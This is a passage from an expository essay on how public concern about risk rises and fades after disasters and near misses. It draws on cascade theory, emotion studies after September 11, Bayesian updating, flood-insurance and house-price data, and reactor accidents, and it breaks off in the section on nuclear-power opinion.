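Part of the rise in concern is an informational cascade, in which people who know little rely on what others seem to believe. Suppose a factory is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each resident has a private hint that is right two times in three. The first two residents both say it is dangerous. The third has a hint that it is safe. The two earlier statements give odds of 4 to 1 in favour of danger, and her own hint reduces them to 2 to 1, so she sensibly agrees with the others. The fourth resident knows that she would have agreed either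 way, so he learns nothing from her and also agrees, whatever his own hint. Soon thirty people agree on the basis of two hints. If the factory is safe, there is a 1-in-9 chance that the first two hints are both wrong.

Kuran and Sunstein stress that joining an informational cascade is not irrational. But it would be a mistake to treat thirty statements from people in a cascade as thirty independent pieces of evidence.

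In a reputational cascade, people say what they think others want to hear, to win approval or avoid criticism. This is the misreporting problem from the dam example. It can make worry appear to rise and later fade, because residents who were never worried may say they are while the pressure lasts and stop once it has passed.

Kuran and Sunstein use the term availability entrepreneurs for people who try to start cascades that help their cause. Environmental groups drew attention to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island when they called for stricter regulation, and campaigners working for corporations publicised huge damages awards to build support for limits on lawsuits. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns can force a government to deal with a neglected problem. *Story of Availability Campaigns* (2009) gives this benefit more weight and argues that public pressure can produce important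 laws that a stagnant legislature would not otherwise pass.

Kuran and Sunstein's main cases are the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State, the use of the chemical Alar on apples, and the explosion of TWA Flight 800. They chose these cases as examples of harmful cascades, so the cases show that cascades can do harm but not how often they do.

### Fear, anger and the policies people want

People who saw the same attack on television and remember it equally well can still disagree about the chance of another. An experiment after September 11, with a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88, found that such estimates depend partly on whether people are frightened or angry (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003, *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*).

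The team first surveyed people nine days after the attacks, according to Carnegie Mellon News' *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism*. Eight weeks later, it surveyed them again through web-connected televisions. Before answering, a random half saw media coverage meant to frighten them, including a report on bioterrorism. The other half saw coverage meant to anger them, including a report of some Arabs celebrating the attacks. The researchers had used pilot tests to choose the clips, as one of them explains in Schneier on Security's *Security Perception* (2008).

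People in the fear group gave higher estimates of the risk from terrorism and planned more precautions than people in the anger group. Carnegie Mellon News mentions only these two groups. Without a neutral group, the experiment can't show how much each emotion contributed to the difference, though reports of the study usually describe fear as raising perceived risk and anger as lowering it.

Emotions that people already felt showed the same pattern. Men were angrier than women about terrorism and made less pessimistic estimates, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of the gap between men's and women's estimates. This result is correlational, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment.

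Lerner and colleagues had used appraisal-tendency theory, which holds that an emotion carries over into later judgments, to predict that fear and anger would have opposite effects. Fear comes with a sense that events are uncertain and outside one's control, so a frightened person expects more harm and wants protection from it. Anger comes with a sense that somebody is to blame and can be stopped, so an angry person is more confident and wants to act against those responsible.

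The groups also differed on policy. ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reports that angry people tended to support tougher measures. The anger group favored deporting foreigners without valid visas more strongly than the fear group, which was more supportive of better relations with the Muslim world. In *The Role of Perceived Collective Anger and Fear on Policy Support*, Kim (2010) found that people who thought most Americans were angry about the attacks gave more support to military intervention and anti-immigration policy, largely because they were angry themselves.

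*Threat Anxiety and Support of Anti Terrorism Policies* (Huddy, Feldman and colleagues, 2005) cites research in which anxiety made people overestimate risks and avoid them. An anxious person may therefore be wary of a dangerous military response, even to a serious threat.

The dominant emotion after an event may therefore determine what kind of law people want. Residents may ask for higher walls after a flood with no obvious culprit, but if a dam failed and its owner had hidden an inspection report, they may care more about sending the owner to prison, which does less to make other dams safe. Anger may also make people too confident in the measures they get. In Medical News Today (2005), Fischhoff warned that angry citizens may overestimate the chance that anti-terrorism programmes will succeed.

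### Whether the rise is an overreaction

After September 11, people in the emotion study put their own chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year at about 20%. At that rate, 57 million of the country's 285 million people would have been hurt. Taken literally, the estimate looks like an overreaction, but people use percentages loosely, and some may have meant only that an attack on them was unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

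Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argues that strong emotion makes people focus on how bad an outcome would be and give too little attention to how likely it is. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, report two experiments that support this. When they described the cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water vividly, people offered to pay no more to remove a risk ten times as large. People also asked for about the same payment to accept a painful but harmless electric shock whether its probability was 1% or 100%.

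These experiments show that people can be insensitive to probability, which is not quite the same as overreacting. Someone who would pay $100 to remove either a small risk or one ten times larger may be paying too much to remove the small risk or too little to remove the large one. A critic who calls a rise in perceived risk excessive also needs to say how far a careful person would have revised the estimate.

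Bayesian statistics gives a way to calculate that. Suppose experts expect one serious accident per 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. They are unsure of this rate and describe their uncertainty with a gamma distribution, which works as if they had already seen *a* accidents in *b* reactor-years. Its mean is a/b. If *k* accidents then happen in *t* reactor-years, at a constant rate and independently of each other, the new mean is

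(a + k) / (b + t)

Now one accident happens in 4,000 reactor-years. The right revision depends on how much past experience the original estimate was worth.

| Estimate worth | Before | Calculation | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 past accident | 1 in 10,000 | 2 / 14,000 | 1 in 7,000 | 43% |
| 10 past accidents | 1 in 10,000 | 11 / 104,000 | about 1 in 9,450 | 6% |
| 100 past accidents | 1 in 10,000 | 101 / 1,004,000 | about 1 in 9,940 | 0.6% |

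If the experts' estimate rests on as much evidence as one accident would provide, they are 90% sure that the true rate is between about 1 in 195,000 and 1 in 3,300, so one more accident can reasonably change their estimate a lot. With ten accidents' worth of evidence, the range narrows to about 1 in 18,400 to 1 in 6,400. Signal value therefore has a sensible basis. An accident in a new technology resembles the top row, while a train crash resembles the bottom row because railways have a long accident record.

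In this model, however, the estimate cannot rise above the newly observed rate of 1 in 4,000, which is two and a half times the original. People would need some other reason to justify a larger increase. For example, if the accident revealed that operators had falsified their safety tests, people would be right to discard the old estimate.

The model also predicts that the estimate will fall slowly. However strong the original estimate was, the industry would need another 6,000 reactor-years without an accident to bring it back to 1 in 10,000, because the new record would then be one accident in 10,000 reactor-years. A fleet of 400 reactors would take 15 years to do this. For the estimate worth one past accident, half of the increase would disappear in about six years.

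If perceived risk returns to its baseline within months, the lack of further accidents in that time can't explain the drop. New evidence could, for instance if an inquiry traces the accident to a valve that no other plant uses. Without such evidence, either the public overreacted at first or it has since forgotten something it should have remembered, perhaps because news coverage shifted to other subjects. This reasoning applies only to perceived risk. Worry can reasonably fall faster, as it did in October 2001, because people who still expect another attack need not stay frightened.

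## Why near misses sometimes alarm and sometimes reassure

A disaster usually raises concern at first, but a near miss can raise or lower it. Suppose a hurricane heads for a coastal town, weakens a few hours before landfall and does no damage. One resident thinks she almost lost her house and buys storm shutters. Her neighbour thinks the street has proved safe in a hurricane and decides to stay at home for the next one.

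Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, define a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance. They exclude disasters averted by last-minute heroic effort. This definition makes the neighbour's mistake easy to see. The storm never tested his house, so he couldn't learn from it whether the house would survive one.

### "It was avoided" and "it almost happened"

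Dillon's *Close encounters* distinguishes a resilient near miss, a disaster that was avoided, from a vulnerable near miss, a disaster that almost happened. The neighbour saw the storm as a resilient near miss, and the woman with the shutters saw it as a vulnerable one. Most near misses can be read either way.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, first tested how people judge a manager who gets lucky. Students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from the failed manager's. If only luck separates a near miss from a failure, the near-miss manager deserved a rating much closer to the failed manager's.

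In the next experiments, people chose between a safer and a riskier course of action, and those who knew about near misses chose the riskier one more often. In one experiment, everyone saw data on how often failures occurred, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. In another, participants planned daily operations in a computer simulation and could look up estimates of wheel damage, and the students received payoffs.

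Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the calculated probability of a failure from "felt" risk, which is how dangerous the situation seems. Felt risk dropped, but people did not necessarily think that failure had become less probable. Dillon suspects that people imagine milder consequences because they remember an occasion when nothing bad happened. A pollster who asked only about the chance of a failure might therefore miss the change.

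Hurricane experiments found the same pattern. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, described an approaching hurricane to three groups. One group knew nothing about earlier near misses, one read about a near miss with no bad consequences, and one read about a near miss that included some conspicuous harm. Those who read about the harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than either of the other groups. Their general willingness to take risks hadn't changed, but they were more optimistic, and this optimism statistically accounted for the effect on their decisions.

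How much a vulnerable near miss increases precautions depends on the comparison. Dillon writes that people with a vulnerable near miss in mind are more likely to take precautions than people with a resilient one in mind. But *Interpreting Near Misses* (Sandman, 2014) reports that people told about a vulnerable near miss take about as many precautions as people told about no near miss. The difference in these experiments therefore came mainly from resilient near misses reducing precautions below the baseline.

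These experiments are better evidence that near misses can reassure people than that they can't alarm them, because most use short written scenarios about hazards that people already know. Reading about a storm is much less frightening than hiding from one, and fear can raise perceived risk by itself, as the experiment after September 11 suggested.

### When reassurance is reasonable

Sandman, a risk communication consultant, offers an explanation in which both alarm and reassurance can be rational. If people know what fraction of near misses turn into accidents, another near miss means more danger. If they don't know, each near miss that ends harmlessly is evidence that the fraction is small. A worker who has seen a tank "almost explode" hundreds of times may sensibly conclude that it wasn't close to exploding.

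The Bayesian method from the previous section can show when each effect wins. Suppose a dam develops a serious crack once in 20 years on average, and one crack in five leads to a burst, so the yearly risk of a burst is 1%. Let the estimate of how often cracks appear be worth *a* past cracks, and the estimate of how they end be worth *n* past cracks. Then a crack appears and the dam holds. If the two estimates are independent and hardly any time has passed, the new risk is

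old risk × (a + 1)/a × n/(n + 1)

When a crack doesn't end in a burst, cracks seem more common, which raises the estimated risk of a burst, but each crack also seems less likely to end in one, which lowers it.

| Estimate of how often cracks appear (*a*) | Estimate of how cracks end (*n*) | Yearly risk of a burst after the near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 1 past crack | Worth 20 past cracks | 1.9% |
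| Worth 5 past cracks | Worth 5 past cracks | 1.0% |
| Worth 20 past cracks | Worth 1 past crack | 0.5% |

The risk rises when *a* is smaller than *n* and falls when *a* is larger. People on a hurricane coast are close to the bottom row because they know storms come but have little idea what one would do to their house. Someone who had assumed, on little evidence, that a new technology never goes wrong is closer to the top row, which is consistent with the signal value of an accident like Three Mile Island.

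This defence doesn't cover everything in the experiments. Participants given failure data should learn very little from one lucky escape, because their *n* is already large. That is presumably why the 2012 paper's abstract calls the resulting underestimate of danger illegitimate (quoted in Schneier, 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*).

Sandman thinks safety professionals are almost the only people who see near misses as warnings before an accident happens. He says he hasn't found a study that tests his explanation, and the NASA staff's generous ratings of the lucky manager are a reason to doubt that working with dangerous machines is enough to make people see near misses this way. Professionals can also read too much into near misses. After a tank explodes, investigators look for earlier near misses and nearly always find some, but they also need to check whether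 the tanks that didn't explode had just as many.

### The Cuban missile crisis

On October 22, 1962, President Kennedy told Americans that the Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba and that the US Navy would blockade the island. Six days later the two governments agreed that the Soviets would remove the missiles. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*, Smith (2003) gathered the polls from before, during and after what he calls the world's closest encounter with nuclear world war.

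In April 1963, 5% of Americans expected a world war within a year, the lowest figure Gallup recorded in the 1950s and 1960s. Another 19% expected one to five years to pass before a world war. Smith concludes that the Cuban missile crisis left people less afraid of nuclear war, as we would expect if they thought of it as a disaster avoided.

The crisis was probably not the only cause of the drop. The previous reading on the five-year question, 53%, is a poor baseline because it came in September 1961, after a confrontation over Berlin. On another Gallup question, the share who saw "much danger" of world war had already fallen from 49% in the summer of 1961 to 37% in June 1962. The 24% was also about the same as the readings in April 1958 and May 1959.

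Salience followed a different path. This table gives the share of Americans who named Cuba as the country's most important problem.

| Date of poll | Named Cuba |
|---|---|
| August 1962 | 2% |
| September 20–25, 1962 | 24% |
| October 19–24, 1962 | 25% |
| November 1962 | 31% |
| December 1962 | 21% |
| September 1963 | 3% |

Most of the rise came before the president's speech, while newspapers were reporting a Soviet military build-up on the island. The initial rise is 29 points when measured from August, but only 7 when measured from September. Smith reports that the figure stayed above 20% through March 1963, so Cuba was still prominent in people's minds only weeks before their expectation of war reached its record low.

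There are no national figures on fear of war from the last week of October. The best substitute is a survey by the National Opinion Research Center in Chicago, which had interviewed people in small Illinois communities that spring. Between October 27 and November 4, it reinterviewed 547 people in two of those communities. The share who had been thinking about "the atomic bomb or fallout" had risen from 27% in the spring to 65%. But only 11.5% had changed their behavior because of Cuba, and about 4% had done anything connected with safety or survival. Among people who drank, 21% said they had drunk more than usual that week and 4% said less.

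Smith argues from the Illinois survey that most people were worried during the Cuban missile crisis but coped. In that survey, 45% thought the Cuban situation had made war between the United States and Russia less likely, and 28% thought it had made war more likely. Popular accounts describe something close to panic, but they rely heavily on memories and on students, such as the Harvard undergraduates whom a professor described as "literally scared for their lives".

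However, the agreement on the missiles came on the second day of a nine-day survey, so many people may have answered after the worst was over. More than half (55%) said they were less worried than when they first heard the news. The survey therefore can't rule out several days of much greater fear. The timing matters less for the answers about behaviour, because people who had stocked a cellar or left town would still have remembered it a week later.

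The Cuban missile crisis also produced little demand for fallout shelters. In January 1963, a national survey asked people to choose the most and least important of eight issues. Only 2% chose fallout shelters as the most important, and 41% chose them as the least. The question measured priorities, so the answers don't show that people opposed shelters. But if the crisis had persuaded many Americans that they might soon need a shelter, they probably wouldn't have ranked shelters last, below issues such as slums and taxes.

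Americans mostly saw the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis as a victory. Kennedy's approval rating rose from 61% in October to 74% in November, then fell back to 61% by the following June. In December 1962, 45% of Americans expected Soviet power to decline in the coming year and 37% expected it to grow. This was the only time between 1960 and 1980 that more people expected a decline than growth.

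Voters were wrong to be reassured by the Cuban missile crisis if luck prevented war. If Kennedy's judgement prevented it, the crisis was some evidence that leaders could manage the next one, and it wasn't a near miss in Tinsley and colleagues' sense. Smith quotes a Soviet general who said that "nuclear catastrophe was hanging by a thread", but the quotation comes from a 1997 publication, and voters in 1963 had mainly their own government's account.

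### Epidemics that fell short of the fear

Sandman was writing in October 2014, after Ebola had spread from West Africa to the United States. Two nurses had caught the virus from a patient in a Dallas hospital, and airlines had removed passengers who had flu-like symptoms and even a remote connection to Africa. All of them had so far tested negative. Most experts and journalists called the removals false alarms, but Sandman pointed out that this judgement would change if a traveller ever infected others on a plane.

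No such infection followed in the United States. That makes the reassuring interpretation much easier to defend, but it doesn't settle whether the precautions were excessive, because a precaution can be worth taking even if it turns out to be unnecessary nine times in ten.

The nurses' infections illustrate a different danger in learning from near misses. Every nurse has broken an infection-control rule without catching anything, and Sandman thinks many conclude that the rules leave room for error. That may be true for most germs, but the same lapse with Ebola can kill. In terms of the dam model, the nurses had good evidence about how lapses end, but it came from milder diseases. The 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic could mislead people in a similar way. It killed thousands of Americans but was milder than health officials had feared. That mildness was specific to the strain, so it is little help in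 predicting how severe the next pandemic will be.

### Whether a false alarm weakens the next warning

On January 13, 2018, people across Hawaii received an official phone alert that a ballistic missile was on its way. There was no missile, but the state took 38 minutes to send a correction to their phones. This was a false alarm rather than a near miss, because avoiding harm took no luck. It gave people a reason to trust the warning system less, but no reason to think missiles were less dangerous.

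Many officials worry that people will ignore a warning if the last one came to nothing, which is often called the "cry wolf" or false-alarm effect. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Later that year, they had to decide whether to leave for Hurricane Fran. Dillon reports that a 1998 study of those decisions by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found no cry-wolf effect, as the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in what people did about Fran.

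A rough calculation shows why one false alarm might matter so little. Suppose two of the last four evacuation warnings were right, so residents give the next one a 50% chance of being right. If it is wrong, their estimate falls to two in five, or 40%. Leaving costs $500, and staying through a real storm costs an average of $10,000 in injuries and lost belongings, so leaving is worthwhile whenever the chance exceeds 5%. It would take 36 false alarms in a row to lower their estimate to 5%. If warnings are already less reliable, or evacuating costs a week's wages, a few false alarms could be enough to make leaving no longer worthwhile.

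The near-miss experiments are contrary evidence, because information about a past hurricane that did no harm made people less likely to protect themselves against the next. But the experiments measured precautions, not trust in forecasters, and people may trust a forecast completely and still expect to be fine. Bertha may also have been an unusually instructive false alarm, because South Carolinians could see the harm it did in North Carolina. In the 2015 experiment, conspicuous harm stopped a near miss from reducing precautions. If the whole coast had had good weather after the warning, people might have been less likely to heed the next one.

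### What tips people towards one reading

Of the influences on how people interpret a near miss, visible harm has the strongest evidence. A storm that flattens a few houses is harder to see as proof of safety than one that turns out to sea, even if the second would have killed more people had it landed. Visible harm is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, however, because the most serious near misses may cause none, as with the Cuban missile crisis, which destroyed no American city.

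When a near miss causes no damage, people need someone to explain how close it came to disaster. Dillon argues that telling people a hazard's cost and probability may not be enough to make them act, because people with different near-miss experiences will evaluate the same facts differently. Sandman advises communicators to stress how lucky the escape was and to show, if it is true, that such events regularly end in accidents. Saying that "safety systems worked as designed" instead encourages people to conclude that safeguards, not luck, prevented the disaster. That may also be accurate, so an honest explanation should include how many safeguards failed and what stopped the last one from failing.

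The person best placed to explain a near miss often has a reason to make the explanation reassuring. A dam's owner, for example, knows the most about how close it came to bursting, but also wants to avoid paying for a new one. Leaders can counter this tendency, at least inside an organisation. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of in-flight anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010, which found that the agency was better at recognising near misses when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. The study didn't assign this emphasis at random, so other changes at NASA may explain part of the difference.

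People also hear about near misses from their neighbours, and Dillon considers it an open question which view prevails when people who felt lucky talk to people who felt safe.

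## How concern fades and how to measure its half-life

Concern that has risen after a disaster or a near miss usually falls again, quickly at first and then more slowly. The simplest formula for this combines the baseline, lasting shift and half-life from the dam example:

C(t) = B + L + T × 2^(−t/h)

C(t) is concern at time t after the peak. In the valley, the baseline B is 30, the lasting shift L is 10, the temporary part of the rise T is 20, and the half-life h is three months. The formula gives 60% at the peak, 50% after three months, 45% after six, and about 41% after a year. The figure in the valley's poll a year after the burst was 40%, well within sampling error of the predicted 41%.

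If we know where a series levels off, two polls are enough to calculate the half-life. Suppose worry is 16 points above its final level two months after a disaster and 6 points above it at eight months. Then

h = 6 × ln 2 / ln(16/6) ≈ 4.2 months

But researchers usually most want to know the final level. In principle, they can estimate both it and the half-life from three equally spaced polls. If worry falls from 60% to 50% in three months and to 45% in the next three, the second fall is half the first, so the half-life is three months. Later falls would be 2.5 points, 1.25 points and so on, adding up to 5 points, so worry should level off at 40%.

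The trouble is that a small error in the third poll changes the answer completely.

| Third poll | Estimated lasting shift | Estimated half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | −3 points | 5.8 months |
| 45% | 10 points | 3.0 months |
| 47% | 16 points | 1.7 months |

A poll of a thousand people is often off by 2 points, which is enough here to change whether the disaster seems to have left people in the valley much more worried than before or slightly calmer. A half-life calculated from a few polls in the first six months is therefore nearly useless unless the samples are very large.

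### Curves with more than one speed

Concern may not have a single half-life. If some of it fades in months and some over decades, the formula needs two temporary parts. According to *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022), Candia and others fitted a curve of this type, C₁e^(−αt) + C₂e^(−βt), to yearly data on citations of papers and patents and on online attention to songs, films and biographies. The larger of α and β is the rate of the fast decline, and the smaller is the rate of the slow decline.

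A possible reason for the two speeds is that societies remember in two ways. Communicative memory lasts while people keep talking about something and fades when they stop. Cultural memory lasts longer because it depends on texts, ceremonies and monuments. This explanation is plausible for disasters too, but attention to an old song is different from fear of a flood. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* also argues that a model of yearly change does not carry over to daily change. Much of the fall in worry after a disaster happens within weeks, so a yearly model may not describe it.

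Another candidate is a power law, which has no fixed half-life because each halving takes longer than the last. If worry in the valley were 30 + 30 × (1 + t/2)^(−0.44), with t in months, the first half of the rise would disappear in about 8 months and half of the remainder in another 37. Worry would eventually return to the baseline, but polling may end before it does.

The table compares the power law with the original formula and with a two-speed curve whose half-lives are three months and ten years. Only the original formula includes a lasting shift.

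| Time after the peak | One half-life plus a lasting shift | Two half-lives | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 months | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year | 41% | 41% | 43% |
| 2 years | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 years | 40% | 36% | 35% |
| 20 years | 40% | 33% | 34% |

Pollsters using ordinary polls couldn't distinguish these curves for the first two years. After ten years the first curve is 4 or 5 points above the others, but by then, at the rate of drift assumed earlier, unrelated events would have moved opinion by about 22 points. So a "lasting shift" in a poll series may be a slow decline that the pollster hasn't followed for long enough. The difference hardly matters to a legislator who needs public support for the next five years, but it matters a lot for a hazard that might not strike for fifty years.

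### Five reasons for the fall

The shape of the curve says little about why concern is falling. The causes predict different things, though, and researchers can look for those.

| Cause | What should fall | What should bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | All the attitudes, and fastest among people who never experienced the disaster | A reminder, such as an anniversary or a documentary |
| Other news | Salience, with little change in perceived risk | A quiet month in the news |
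| Habituation | Worry, even if perceived risk stays high | An unfamiliar danger, more than a repeat of the old one |
| Quiet years taken as evidence of safety | Perceived risk, slowly where people know a long record | Another disaster |
| Government action | Demand for more protection, but not support for the protection people already have | Cuts or repeal |

The best-known theory of why concern fades is that other news displaces it. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public interest in most American domestic "crises" reflects a regular cycle more than changes in real conditions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists the five stages. At first the public ignores the problem, although some experts may already be alarmed. Then comes "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", after which the public realises how much progress would cost. Interest gradually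 declines, and the problem enters a "post-problem" stage, in which it gets less attention, with occasional revivals.

Downs's issue-attention cycle combines several causes of fading interest. People may lose interest because a new problem has reached the news, because they are bored, or because they have realized how much a solution would cost. The stages can also last for different lengths of time depending on the issue, so the theory is hard to refute because it predicts that interest will rise and fall but not what the half-life will be. A sharper test would compare similar disasters followed by either busy or quiet months of news. If displacement by other news is the main cause, salience should fall faster in the busy months, while people's estimates of the chance of another disaster should hardly differ.

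Habituation means reacting less to something after repeated exposure. A resident who hears a dam's warning siren tested every week will probably stop flinching long before she decides the dam is safe. Habituation would explain a fall in worry without a fall in perceived risk, which Gallup's polls showed in October 2001. During COVID-19, people called a related idea "pandemic fatigue."

Government action can reduce demand for safety measures even if everybody remembers the disaster perfectly. In the thermostatic model of the political scientist Christopher Wlezien, people want more of a policy when the government provides less than they prefer, much as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room is too cold:

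demand for more = preferred level − current level

Suppose the valley's residents want the council to spend $5 million a year on dams, and it does. After the flood they want $9 million, which is $4 million more than the council spends. The council raises spending to $8 million, and the gap falls to $1 million. A pollster who asks whether the council should spend more will find that support has fallen sharply, although residents still want $9 million. If a later council cuts spending to $6 million, support for more spending should rise again without another flood.

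This would fit Americans' continued support in 2009 for the security measures introduced after September 11. It is also a reason to ask people after a disaster both whether the government should do more and whether it should keep the measures it has already taken. The model requires people to notice what the government is doing, and they are probably more likely to notice airport searches than spending on dam inspections.

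Timing alone rarely shows whether concern faded because the government acted or for another reason. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* found that organisational activity on an issue peaks with public concern or just after it. Concern would therefore start falling around the time the government responded, whether the response satisfied people or they had moved on. Comparing places where the government acted with similar places where it didn't would be more informative.

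### What homeowners do after a flood

Answering a poll is free, so researchers also look at how people spend money. American homeowners decide each year whether to buy flood insurance. The federal government sets the rates, and flooding does not raise a particular house's rate. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared insurance purchases in flooded and unflooded communities in the same state and year, using 643 large floods between 1990 and 2007.

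The number of insurance policies per person showed no trend before a flood. It rose 8% in the year of the flood and peaked the next year at 9% above its earlier level. In a town where 100 of 1,000 households had insurance, a 9% increase would mean about nine more insured households. The number of policies then declined steadily, and after nine years the remaining effect was no longer statistically significant. Purchases rose by about the same amount after high-cost floods as after low-cost ones.

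Some people who accept federal disaster aid must keep flood insurance, so part of the rise may reflect that rule rather than a change in their beliefs. Gallagher calculates that 97% of policyholders buy insurance by choice rather than because of mandatory purchase laws, but the share could be lower among people who have just received aid.

Nine years is the time until the effect became too small to detect, not its half-life. That time depends on the size of the initial jump and the amount of data. If an effect below about 2% (a guess) could not be detected in Gallagher's data, and the effect took nine years to fall from 9% to 2%, its half-life was about four years.

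Homeowners also bought insurance after floods they had only seen on television. In dry communities that shared a TV market with a flooded one, policies per person rose about 3%, however far away the flood was. The effect persisted for six years, with estimates between 2.8% and 3.6% during the first five. That looks more like a plateau followed by a drop than steady exponential decay, so the basic formula may not suit people who weren't flooded themselves.

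These data help test explanations for why concern fades. The same rise and decline occurred when another flood hit the same community, which is evidence against habituation and makes new flood defences an unlikely explanation. New defences are also unlikely because the United States had built most of its large flood-control projects before 1980. Other news may have played some part, because local stations seem to have carried fewer flood stories in months with an important national event.

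Gallagher also tested whether quiet years could explain the decline. Suppose two towns have each flooded five times in 49 years, and this year only one of them floods. The records are now six floods in 50 years and five in 50, so homeowners in the flooded town should estimate their yearly risk as 20% higher than in the other town. If each town floods once more over the next ten years, the records will be seven floods in 60 years and six in 60, and the estimate should still be 17% higher. Homeowners who used the whole record would therefore react modestly to a new flood and keep most of that reaction for decades.

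Homeowners reacted more strongly and reverted sooner than this model predicts. Gallagher got a better fit by assuming that people give older floods less weight. For example, if a flood loses 16% of its remaining weight each year, the half-life formula shows that its weight halves in about four years.

It is less clear whether concern fades because individuals forget or because newcomers replace the people who remember. After a flood, insurance purchases fell quickly in growing communities but stayed fairly flat in shrinking ones, where more of the residents had been there for the flood. However, the response did not differ significantly between counties with more people moving in and counties with fewer. Gallagher had no records that followed individual households, which would be the obvious way to settle the question.

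### House prices and medieval villages

House prices reflect the opinions of buyers, many of whom lived elsewhere when the flood happened. Bin and Landry (2013), in *Changes in implicit flood risk premiums*, compared sales inside and outside the flood zones of Pitt County, North Carolina. They found no discount for houses in flood zones before Hurricane Fran in 1996, a 5.7% discount after Fran, and an 8.8% discount after Hurricane Floyd in 1999.

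In a separate analysis of later sales, from a period without serious storm flooding, the discount was between 6.0% and 20.2%, but it shrank over time and had essentially disappeared five or six years after Floyd. Bin and Landry suggest that buyers may not know about flood risks and insurance requirements when they make an offer. Some of the early discount could also reflect damage to the houses, and that part would disappear as owners made repairs.

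The estimated discount depends heavily on the period studied. Bin and Landry's *Property Values and Flood Risk*, an earlier version of the study, found that being in a flood plain had no significant effect on prices in 2002–2008. Averaging over a whole period can hide a discount that fades partway through it.

Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied 1,293 Czech towns and villages founded around the time of seven extreme floods on the Vltava river between 1118 and 1845. They measured how high each settlement stood above the nearest watercourse. Settlements founded in the 25 years after a flood were on higher ground than those founded in the 25 years before. Those founded in the next 25 years were at about the pre-flood height again. A curve that rose and then fell fitted the data significantly better than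 a straight line (p = 0.015).

Fanta and colleagues conclude that the memory of a flood protects people only while eyewitnesses are alive. The evidence for this is mixed. New settlements moved uphill in the Vltava basin, but they moved uphill by more in the rest of the country, which was supposed to be the control area. The researchers think this happened because many of the floods struck there too, which is plausible but leaves them without an unaffected group. Among the 252 settlements in valleys with mapped flood zones, the share built inside the zones did not differ significantly before and after floods.

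People may also have remembered the danger but accepted it and moved back towards rivers, because they needed water every day and expected an extreme flood perhaps once in a century. Some founding dates are also imprecise, since archaeologists can sometimes date a medieval settlement only to the nearest century or half-century, although most of the settlements in the study are from the better-documented 17th to 19th centuries.

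### Why five years, nine years and a generation may be the same answer

A half-life of about four years could produce all three durations, even though they look very different. Gallagher's figure of nine years comes from a national dataset, in which a small effect can still be detected. With the same half-life, an 8.8% discount on house prices would shrink to about 3.4% after five and a half years, which might be too small to detect in sales from one county.

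The Czech result can fit a four-year half-life, even though the response appeared to last 25 years, because Fanta and colleagues grouped settlements into 25-year periods and couldn't have observed a shorter response directly. If the initial reaction halved every four years, it would average 23% of its starting size over the first 25 years and less than 1% over the next 25. Their data would then show a generation of caution followed by a return to the old height, even though most of the caution had gone within a decade. A half-life of 25 years would fit worse, since the second generation would keep half of the first generation's extra height.

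None of this proves that the half-lives are equal. The people in these studies were making different decisions, and a founder choosing a village site had more reason to think about the next century than a homeowner renewing a one-year policy. But the number of years after which a study stops finding an effect shouldn't be read as how long the memory lasts.

Behaviour can also outlast the attitude that caused it. A frightened homeowner might buy insurance and keep renewing it for years because that is easier than thinking about it again, even if her worry has a half-life of months. Gallagher suggests that multi-year or automatically renewing policies could keep purchases near their post-flood peak, and that this would probably leave homeowners better off because they otherwise tend to underinsure. However, most of them pay 30 to 40% more than the government's estimate of their expected damage,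 which weakens the case.

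## What Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did to attitudes toward nuclear power

Researchers can study hundreds of floods but only two twentieth-century reactor accidents that pollsters followed in many countries. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, and Gallup's *Nuclear Power Plant Fears* describes the radiation leak as relatively minor. The accident caused great alarm but so little physical harm that it was close to a near miss.

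On April 26, 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and burned. *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk* (Hohenemser and Renn, 1988) reports that the explosion and the firefighting killed 31 people and that fallout reached most of the Northern Hemisphere. It puts later cancer deaths at up to 28,000 worldwide over 50 years. But many experts thought the true number could be as low as zero, because the estimate assumes that small doses do proportionally as much harm as large ones.

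### American opinion through both accidents

American support for nuclear power was already falling before Three Mile Island. In Harris polls, supporters outnumbered opponents by three to one in the mid-1970s but by only two to one in October 1978, according to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*. Using the mid-1970s figure as the baseline would therefore overstate the accident's effect.

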